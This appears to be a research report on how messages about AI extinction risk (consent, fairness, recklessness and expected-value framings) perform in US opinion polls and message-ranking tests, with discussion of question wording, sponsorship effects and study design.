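# Consent, fairness and expected-value messages about AI extinction risk: what the tests show

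## The competing messages and how they are tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. Some researchers, including some at those companies, think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone. Campaigners who want governments to slow or stop the work have to win over a public that mostly does not follow AI research. Some point out that nobody agreed to the danger. Others accuse the companies of carelessness, or of keeping the gains while everyone shares the risk. Still others multiply a probability of extinction by the number of people who would die. To learn which arguments work, pollsters, advocacy groups and academics have run message tests, in which they show people one or more messages and measure their ratings, beliefs, policy support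 or actions.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, one of the most prominent warnings, contains none of these arguments. It is a single sentence, signed by AI experts and public figures, that calls for making the prevention of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not give a probability, blame any company or mention permission. A framing is the reason to care that an advocate adds to this claim.

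### Four framings

The main point of a consent framing is that people face a danger they never agreed to. The writer Émile P. Torres makes this charge directly in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), an essay published under a summary line about companies "unilaterally deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the consent of the people." The campaign website *Do not accept* presents the same complaint as a mock terms-of-service agreement. It lists the things AI companies have "signed you up for", opens each item with "You accept that", and follows it with a reminder that you don't have to.

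A fairness framing objects instead that a few gain from AI development while everyone bears the risk. Messages that make only this argument are hard to find. The closest comes from Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, one of four advocacy groups that sued to stop five AI companies from developing and releasing new models. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, he wants a freeze until Americans "have a say and a stake" in the technology's future, which he does not want to leave to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech CEOs." His demand for a "stake" is about fairness, but he also asks for a "say," which is about consent.

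Recklessness framing, the claim that AI companies act carelessly or race ahead despite known dangers, has had the largest audience recently. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who said he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Seven months earlier the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used a similar image to criticise governments, saying that it was a total dereliction of duty to let private entities "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026).

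Finally, an expected-value framing multiplies the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake, sometimes including future generations. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) supposes that a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. That is an average of 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on." This is an academic's example rather than a campaign slogan, and Häggström does not fully trust it himself.

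### The expected-value sum, and why a consent objection can do without it

The calculation is short. If p is the probability of extinction and N is the number of people who would die, the expected number of deaths is p × N. For a 1% chance of killing about 8 billion people:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The expected toll of 80 million deaths is an average. In 99 cases out of 100 AI kills no one, and in the remaining case it kills all 8 billion people. The average is useful because it puts an uncertain catastrophe on the same scale as more ordinary losses, and it rises in proportion to the probability of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). At 10%, the expected toll is 800 million.

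Counting future generations makes the expected toll much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated, on what Häggström describes as conservative assumptions, that 10^16 people could still live on Earth. One per cent of that is 100 trillion, 1.25 million times the earlier answer. Even a one-in-a-million risk carries an expected toll of 10 billion, more than the number of people alive today.

The method starts to look suspicious with Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that people colonise other galaxies or move their minds into computers. With some of these, a probability of 10^-30 still yields trillions of expected deaths. Häggström points out that crossing a street probably carries a greater chance than that of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so anyone who took the calculation literally could never cross one. The problem resembles Pascal's Wager, the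 argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should settle whether to believe in God. Decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. Häggström concludes that an answer of 8,000 deaths deserves serious weight but does not by itself prove that taking the risk is wrong.

A second difficulty, which matters more for campaigners, is that a complete expected-value calculation has to include the benefits of AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, arguing that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. So a listener can accept the arithmetic and still favour building the technology. Häggström replies that such risks accumulate. If every new model carried an independent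 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%.

A consent objection doesn't require such a calculation. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers can refuse without having to estimate what their lives are worth. The driver at least asks them, whereas Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has in Häggström's words asked "very few or perhaps none" of his 8 billion fellow humans.

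The consent argument still depends partly on probability. Häggström says he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10^-30 chance of a fatal accident, whether or not he was asked. A listener who thinks AI extinction happens only in films sees no risk that would require their consent. Once the danger is believable, citing a larger death toll does not strengthen the argument.

The consent message has a philosophical problem of its own. In medicine, informed consent means that each patient can refuse. Häggström discusses a dilemma from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk: if every person can veto a project that affects everyone, no such project can ever go ahead, but if people cannot opt out, "informed consent" is the wrong name for what they have given. Häggström therefore settles for collective consent, which would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and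 voters who understand it. This is a weaker demand than the slogan suggests, because a government could meet it while millions of people still objected.

The four framings differ in what it would take to answer them. Thorough precautions would answer the charge of recklessness, but a careful company would still not have anyone's permission. A vote in favour of building superintelligence would give that permission without changing the expected number of deaths. Sharing the profits would meet part of the fairness complaint but would not reduce the danger. The expected-value argument changes only if disaster becomes less likely or the benefit weighed against it becomes larger.

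### Real messages mix the framings

Advocates usually combine these arguments. Coxon's thread is mainly about recklessness, but he also objected to who gets to decide. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports that he called Anthropic's strategy a "hubristic gamble" that people should not settle inside a company's internal chat system. Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026), alleged recklessness and hinted at unfairness when he said that the "richest, most powerful people in the world" were building "a runaway train with no brakes". *Do not accept* is mainly about consent, but much of what it lists is evidence of recklessness, such as safety commitments that companies made and then dropped.

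William Lawrence, a Democratic nominee for the US House in Michigan, comes closer to an expected-value message. Common Dreams quoted him as saying that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and that even a 5% chance of a loose bioweapon, of authoritarians using AI to entrench their power, or of a rogue AI hacker wrecking the economy was "too great." He gives a probability and some terrible outcomes but doesn't multiply the probability by the severity of the outcomes, and none of them is extinction. A study that tested his words could not show which part of the message caused any effect.

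Audiences also hear things that speakers did not intend. Axios argues that people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but that outsiders hear something closer to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. If so, a bare probability can work as a recklessness message, because people naturally ask why anyone is still building the technology. This is a journalist's reading, and the article offers no survey data for it, but it is plausible enough that researchers should not assume people interpret a percentage simply as a probability.

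Message tests also measure only whether a message persuades, not whether its argument is good. Häggström sees much merit in longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. But he has come to regard it as "an impractical detour" in arguing for action on AI, on the grounds that the same technology threatens the listener and the listener's family within years. Conversely, a consent message may persuade people who have never considered Hansson's veto problem, but persuading them does not resolve it.

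### What a test can measure

Two studies can both report that a message "works" and mean quite different things by it. The outcomes that matter here are:

1. How compelling people rate the message.
2. Believed probability, the chance people give to AI causing extinction.
3. Concern, or how worried they say they are. Someone can put the chance at 1% and lose sleep over it, or put it at 20% and shrug.
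4. Policy support, such as whether they favour a pause in AI development.
5. Salience: how high they rank the issue among all the problems they care about.
6. Action, for instance signing a petition, contacting a representative or changing a vote. Surveys usually have to settle for what people say they would do.

Concern about AI can be widespread even when people rank other problems as more important. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. When the Seismic Foundation, where both lead authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this ranking matters more for policy than stated concern, because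 elites and institutions decide what happens on issues the public does not press.

In the same paper, the team wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative, but it measured this indirectly, by asking respondents to pick the messages they found most and least compelling. People may act on the messages they find compelling, but the team's focus groups give a reason for doubt. Participants cared deeply about losing jobs to AI, yet they rarely connected the threat to political action and often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

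### Kinds of study

The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it. The firm published that result the day after Coxon resigned, but a single poll records opinion at only one moment, so it cannot show whether his posts changed anyone's mind.

Ranking tests usually use maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling messages from small sets. The result is a relative ranking, so even the lowest-ranked message can persuade people who read it.

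In before-and-after studies, participants answer the same question before and after they encounter an argument. This shows how much their answers change, but without a comparison group, some of the change may be a demand effect, which occurs when participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants.

In a focus group, a moderator leads a small discussion and people explain their reactions in their own words. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their moment-by-moment approval as they hear a message. Both methods can suggest why a phrase works or fails, though the groups are normally too small to represent a whole population. Researchers also ask people how much worse they think extinction is than a disaster with survivors, which bears on whether the future-generations part of the expected-value argument persuades them at all.

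Randomised experiments offer the best evidence about cause. The researcher randomly assigns people to see different messages, so the groups should be similar on average in age, politics, existing fear of AI, and even traits the researcher never thought to measure. If the groups' later answers differ by too much to be luck, the messages must have caused the difference, which is called the treatment effect.

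As an invented example, suppose 500 people read a consent message and 500 read an expected-value message, and 62% of the first group and 57% of the second then support a pause. The treatment effect is 5 percentage points in favour of consent. With groups of that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. With 5,000 people in each group, the margin would be about 2 points, and the same result would be convincing. An experiment like this, with messages about AI extinction that differ only in their framing, would be the most direct way to compare the two arguments. A search of published work up to October 2026 found no such study.

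## Opinion polls on extinction, company conduct and slowing AI

A national poll can show how much of a message people already accept, but not whether the message works. American pollsters have asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, whether AI companies behave responsibly, and whether AI development should be slowed or stopped. A voter can hold one of these concerns without the others, for example by distrusting OpenAI but finding talk of extinction absurd, or by fearing extinction but still wanting American companies to stay ahead of China.

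### Fear of extinction

The most useful baseline is a June 2023 survey in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement to 2,407 US adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. A few weeks earlier, Rethink Priorities (2023) had asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war, and more people picked climate change, asteroids and pandemics than AI. These results are compatible, because people can agree that AI should be among the world's priorities without thinking it is the greatest danger.

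In the June survey, respondents also gave a percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%, so an advocate who says Americans put the risk at 26% is quoting a higher figure than most of them gave. The question format also affected the answers. In April, when Rethink Priorities used a verbal scale, 66% chose "not at all likely", but in June only about 13% answered 0%. Part of that gap may come from the different time frames, since the April questions covered the next 10 and 50 years.

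Answers seem to depend on the time frame given. A YouGov poll from the same spring set no time limit, and 44% called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10.

More recent polls give a wide spread of figures:

- In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).
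- Between 29 May and 3 June 2026 the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct.
- From 13 to 15 September 2026 the firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives 17% who called that outcome "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one, which makes 63% in all.
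- On 30 September 2026 Quinnipiac University published a national poll of adults. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Fear almost certainly didn't halve in eight months and then almost triple in four, as these figures would imply if they were a single series. A voter who, like Evan Hubinger, puts the chance of extinction a little above 10% could tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, Politico that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned, without changing their mind. "Destroy humanity" is also looser than "extinct", since some people may take it to include a collapse with survivors.

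Most people who think AI is likely to cause extinction do not treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Everyday worry was also low in the 2023 surveys. In April, 72% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all. Rethink Priorities suggested that a large "very concerned" figure may lead readers to imagine an active anxiety that most respondents do not feel.

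People who worry about AI are often thinking of human misuse or damage to politics and the economy, rather than a rogue system. Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, against 33% for autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), however, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In April 2026, Chapman University included AI for the first time in its annual survey of American fears, which polled 1,221 adults. The Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that two AI fears entered the top ten: damage to the political process (51.9%) and to the economy (49.7%).

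In the newest poll found for this report, the firm Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults in Russia between 3 and 6 November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% called them justified and 31% exaggerated. The share who called them justified was 68% among those over 60 and 49% among those under 30.

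### Judgements of the companies

Distrust of AI companies is at least as common as fear of extinction. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. 3% trusted them a lot.

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about a version of the recklessness complaint over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73% worried that companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. "Serious harm to society" is broad enough that a parent worried about chatbots or a programmer worried about work could agree as readily as someone who fears extinction.

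Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked more directly about superintelligence in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. It defined superintelligent AI as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of those surveyed, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system, and 58% opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

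Politico's pollsters also asked whether AI leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity believe it. About half of respondents thought they do, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make the products look more powerful. This split could matter a good deal for recklessness messages, which often quote the companies' own executives. Someone who thinks the executive is sincere would take the quotation as an admission, while someone who thinks it is marketing would have one more reason to distrust the company and possibly a reason to doubt the danger.

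Some of the distrust of AI companies may apply to anyone with power. In the Chapman survey, the most common fear was corrupt government officials, at 61.1%. Quinnipiac's published findings include no comparison with, say, bank or oil executives, so low trust does not by itself show that people have judged AI companies on their safety record.

### Who should decide

The search found no national poll that asked directly whether companies may expose the public to a risk of extinction without its permission. The closest questions were about who should make the rules. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 62% preferred safety standards led by the federal government, 24% preferred standards led by the companies, and 14% were not sure. The question included an argument for company-led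 standards (companies understand the technology best) and one for federal standards (the risks could affect the public and national security).

Respondents clearly oppose letting companies supervise themselves. But a government could set strict standards without asking the public whether it wants superintelligence, so their answer supports consent only in a weak sense.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should be barred from creating smarter-than-human AI "until they can demonstrate they can control them". The condition is control rather than public permission, so a company that proved its system controllable could go ahead without a vote or any other form of consent. The high agreement is therefore better evidence for the complaint about recklessness than for the complaint about consent.

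*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), an academic survey, studied which institutions Americans would want to govern AI. Respondents rated US dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably, yet they preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships as governors. This suggests that many people would leave private companies some role, which is in some tension with the strongest consent messages.

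### Slowing, pausing and banning

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% think the pace is too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 8 October 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and nearly a third were unsure or did not answer.

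Politico asked whether AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or whether development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Respondents favored a pause by 48% to 31%. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) adds that 22% did not know, and that Trump voters split almost evenly, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News summarized its own poll similarly, saying that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

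The largest majority for a halt is still 68%, from a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reported that 25% opposed the bill and 63% of Republicans supported it. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator sets rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Respondents gave one answer on the whole bill, so the poll doesn't show how many wanted the permanent ban or would have preferred a milder law.

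### What the alternative does to the answer

The AI Policy Institute's surveys show unusually clearly why it matters which alternative a policy is compared with. The institute offered voters three policies, two at a time: no regulation of AI systems, with users responsible for illegal acts; mandatory guardrails for the most advanced models; and a ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proves it safe. It asked the same three questions of 2,830 likely voters in January, reported in its *Generic Toplines* (2026), and again in its June survey.

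| Choice offered | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 81% to 8% | 78% to 8% |
| Ban or no regulation | 62% to 20% | 63% to 17% |
| Ban or guardrails | 22% to 64% | 21% to 66% |

When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose to ban more powerful AI, but only 21% of the same voters did that week when the alternative was guardrails. A campaigner could truthfully report the first figure and an opponent the second, but both would mislead if they left out the alternative. The two results are consistent because most voters appear to rank guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last. Both results barely changed between January and June, so the choice of alternative affected the answers far more than five months of news did.

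The same pattern appears elsewhere in the June survey. 57% wanted no new data centres in their community when the only other choice was a data centre with no AI-specific regulation, compared with 38% when they could choose data centres with AI guardrails. In the January survey, which offered a simple choice on state laws, 52% said states should be free to set their own AI rules. The June survey added a middle position, letting states regulate until Congress passes a federal law. Half of voters chose it, and support for leaving states free to set their own rules fell to 20%.

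In *The AI Safety Majority*, its write-up of the June results, the AI Policy Institute argues that support for oversight holds up across framings, ranging from 78% down to 59%. Support does hold up, but the range does not cleanly measure the effect of framing, because the policies change along with the wording. The 78% chose mandatory guardrails over no regulation. The 59% supported government testing of models before release, after reading that critics thought such testing might slow American AI and give the government too much influence over private companies.

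In 2023, YouGov asked about a pause on some AI research in three different ways and found 58% to 61% in favour. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for it. Rethink Priorities suspected that this wording encouraged people to say they supported a pause, so in its own poll it wrote only that "some" leaders had signed and added that others disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. The softer wording probably explains part of the drop, though one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still found 60%. The two organisations also recruited different people, which can affect results even when the wording hardly changes. For example, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of an AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration in January 2023, while Rethink Priorities, using a very similar question three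 months later, found 70%.

### Sponsors

Many AI polls come from organisations that want a particular answer, and their questions sometimes lead people towards it. In September 2025 the Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be "used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, then gave examples that included biological and nuclear weapons and blackmailing users, and 63% said yes. It is hard to see how a thoughtful person could say no to a question about what "could" happen, and the examples introduced these dangers to anyone who had never considered them.

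Some poll statements also combine two claims. The AI Policy Institute found that 84% of respondents agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of increasingly powerful systems and that Congress should address it. Someone who thinks the risk is small but supports congressional oversight can't express that view by agreeing or disagreeing. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The question was only about AI developed without those safeguards, so the result can't show how many people think the companies are careless.

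Paired statements avoid some of this, because a respondent who tends to agree with everything still has to choose. But the comparison is unfair if one statement is much weaker than the other. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute and Human Statement set pro-safety statements against pro-innovation ones in a poll of 1,004 likely voters. *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*, a page from Safe to Say, a service that tests messages for AI advocates, reports that the pro-safety statement won by a factor of five to seven on every question. A Reuters/Ipsos poll offered a harder choice and found a smaller margin. In that poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Respondents might still reasonably have wondered why the country could not do both.

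Independent pollsters and advocacy groups both find that the public wants rules for AI, so sponsorship doesn't explain the general result. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. Because the question mentions a drawback, that result is more convincing than a larger majority for a benefit with no stated drawback. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The sponsored polls deserve more suspicion on the size of the majority and on how far the rules should go.

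### The change up to autumn 2026

Wording affects answers so much that only repeating the same question can show whether opinion has changed. The longest series here is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) to 55% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and was 53% at the end of September.

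The clear rise came before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since it began asking in March. The September figure has a margin of error of 3 points, and August's is presumably similar, so the increase between the two months could easily be chance. By contrast, the AI Policy Institute's surveys found that the share of likely voters more concerned than excited about AI fell from 65% in January to 56% in June, while more people called themselves neutral.

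There is less evidence about how fear of extinction itself has changed. YouGov found 44% in spring 2023 and 53% in October 2025, which suggests that fear has grown, though the questions may not have matched exactly. Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026 can't be compared with earlier polls that used the same wording, because there are none.

Coxon's thread spread the recklessness message about as widely as any campaign could hope to. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Yet answers to the repeated questions show no clear jump. Those questions are about daily life and society in general, so they might miss a change in how people see extinction or the companies. They also cannot separate the effect of Coxon's words from that of everything else that happened in September, including the companies' own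 calls for caution.

### Agreement and persuasion

The 73% and 74% figures do not show that attacking the companies is the best way to win support, because people can agree with a message without changing what they think or do.

The message that most voters agree with in a poll may not be the one that persuades the most people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 740 of 1,000 voters already think AI executives are untrustworthy, and 600 of the 1,000 favour a pause. An advertisement calling the executives untrustworthy may leave support for a pause at 600, because most viewers have already taken that into account. Another advertisement uses an argument that only 300 accept beforehand. If it convinces 100 more and half of those come to favour a pause, support rises to 650.

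People who already want to stop AI may endorse a complaint about the companies for that reason, so their agreement can also be a result of their policy view rather than its cause. In its April 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities found that people were more likely to support a pause if they expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Fear may have led them to support a pause, but a general dislike of technology companies could have produced the same association by influencing both answers.

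People also agree with statements that seem to support opposite views of AI. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed", and 65.9% agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits. If the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter must have agreed with both. Those answers can be consistent, since a technology can do both things. But an advocate who looked only at the first figure could read it as public support for stopping AI, and an AI company could read the second as support for its work.

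The polls do not give a comparable score for the expected-value framing either. Rethink Priorities asked people for a probability, but the search found no national poll that asked whether multiplying it by billions of lives made them more willing to act. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters already expect extinction but leave AI off their list of top issues. Another statement they agree with may change very little for these voters. A message aimed at them would have to make AI matter more to them than the cost of living or whatever else they put first.

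## Ranking tests of extinction against other AI concerns

Voters who expect AI to cause extinction but give priority to other issues are comparing AI with all other political issues. Trippenbach and colleagues tested a narrower comparison, between a warning about extinction and other complaints about AI. They gave 1,063 Americans this choice on 20 and 21 October 2025, and extinction came last.

The Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State, and the think tank Centre for Future Generations produced the study. The team accepts that AI could cause human extinction, so it had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. But before presenting any test results, it spends much of the paper arguing that extinction warnings do not mobilise the public.

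### How the test worked

The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which here means extinction and similar catastrophes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The team kept the messages similar in length so that length would not sway the choice. It recruited respondents through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

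The simplest way to score a MaxDiff test is to count:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If a message appears 100 times, and people pick it as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times, it scores (40 − 15) ÷ 100 = 0.25. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a zero means people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often.

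Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and some must fall below zero even if all 18 are excellent. If the team had replaced the jobs and children messages with six about minor chatbot errors, such as wrong restaurant opening hours, extinction would probably have scored higher with the same wording.

The test was large enough to give a stable ranking. The 1,063 participants each answered 15 questions containing four messages, which gave 63,780 showings in total, or about 3,500 per message. For a typical message, the 95% margin of error on the score would be about 0.02, or about 0.04 if each person's repeated answers added no new information. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain any large gap between themes. But the large sample does not make up for the small number of messages, only three of which were used to represent everything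 a campaigner might say about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues call the exercise "experimental validation". The random draw makes the ranking fairer, because each message was compared with a similar mix of other messages. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any message made people more willing to sign a petition.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

The paper describes the results by theme as follows.

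| Theme | Overall result | Notable groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Especially strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with the least variation between messages | Strong among women and people aged 65 and over; second choice of non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Mental health | Weak, largely because of one message | More popular among people aged 35 to 44 |
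| Inequality | Weak | Most popular among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average | Fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 |

The team thinks inflation and living costs made job loss feel especially close. It also suspects that fears about global security raised the scores for weapons of mass destruction.

One of the three mental health messages did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. It was a very short story: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." The other two messages average zero. An advocate who saw only the theme average might wrongly give up on mental health as a subject.

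In their summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme did perform poorly, but the summary overstates how uniform the results were. Existential risk ranked worst or second-worst in most groups, and fourth among the youngest adults.

### Which extinction arguments people rejected

In discussing their results, Trippenbach and colleagues quote only the therapist message. They describe the tactics they compared, which included stating a risk, appealing to consensus, pointing to what other people think, and telling a vivid story. But their discussion does not attribute a consent argument, an accusation of recklessness or a probability calculation to any of the three extinction messages. Extinction's last place is therefore a result about the subject of extinction and is not evidence against any of those framings.

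Even if the three extinction messages had each used a different framing, the test would have compared them with one another only occasionally. When a question draws four messages at random from 18, about one question in nine contains two or more of the three, or roughly 1,700 of the 15,945 questions. In about four-fifths of the questions that included an extinction message, that message was compared only with messages on other subjects.

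The team concludes that theme matters more than tactic. Messages about jobs or children did better than those on other themes whichever tactic the team used, although for both themes stating the risk worked better than citing a consensus or telling a story. If the same held for moral arguments, switching an extinction message from expected value to consent would help less than switching its subject to jobs. The test gives some reason to suspect this, but arguing that nobody asked your permission changes a message in a different way than adding a story or citing a consensus does.

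### Inequality and imposed risk

The poor result for inequality messages may not apply to fairness messages about extinction. Both are complaints that a few people gain from AI, but the losers in an inequality message usually lose income or status, while those in a fairness message about extinction may lose their lives. A voter who thinks technology founders earned their billions can still object to a founder risking the voter's life to earn more.

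Extinction messages could still share some of the weakness of inequality messages. If people dislike inequality messages because they sound like a familiar argument about the rich, an extinction message about "billionaire CEOs" might put off the same people. An advocate could check by testing a warning with and without the line about who profits.

Other Seismic research suggests that people do resent how AI is being introduced. In its five-country survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Poorer respondents were also more worried about AI than richer ones. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this to a wider sense of grievance, in which people see AI as something that happens to them. The team discusses this feeling alongside economic disadvantage, but it is at least as close to a complaint about consent as to one about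 income.

British research points to both complaints. The think tank IPPR warns the government of a "techlash" unless it shares AI's benefits with the public. *UK AI Compass*, which sorts the British public into six mindsets about AI, puts more weight on who decides and whether the public has any say. A generous tax on AI profits could satisfy someone's concern about who gains and leave them just as angry about having no say. Neither source tests a message about extinction, so the inequality result is slight evidence against messages about unequal gains and almost no evidence for or against messages about an imposed risk of death.

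### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their worldview and self-esteem. They may then play down or reject the message that reminded them. The researchers apply this to "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They expect such a stark line to catch people's attention and then lose most of them. They add that people who already work on AI safety may be unusually able to hear such warnings and act on them, which would make them poor judges of what persuades everyone else.

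The test's results don't fit this explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten to kill the respondent, yet messages about them did better than messages about extinction. The children theme did very well even though participants in Seismic's focus groups associated it with the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. A defender of the theory could reply that a child's death doesn't remind people of their own, but that doesn't explain why messages about weapons did better than messages about extinction.

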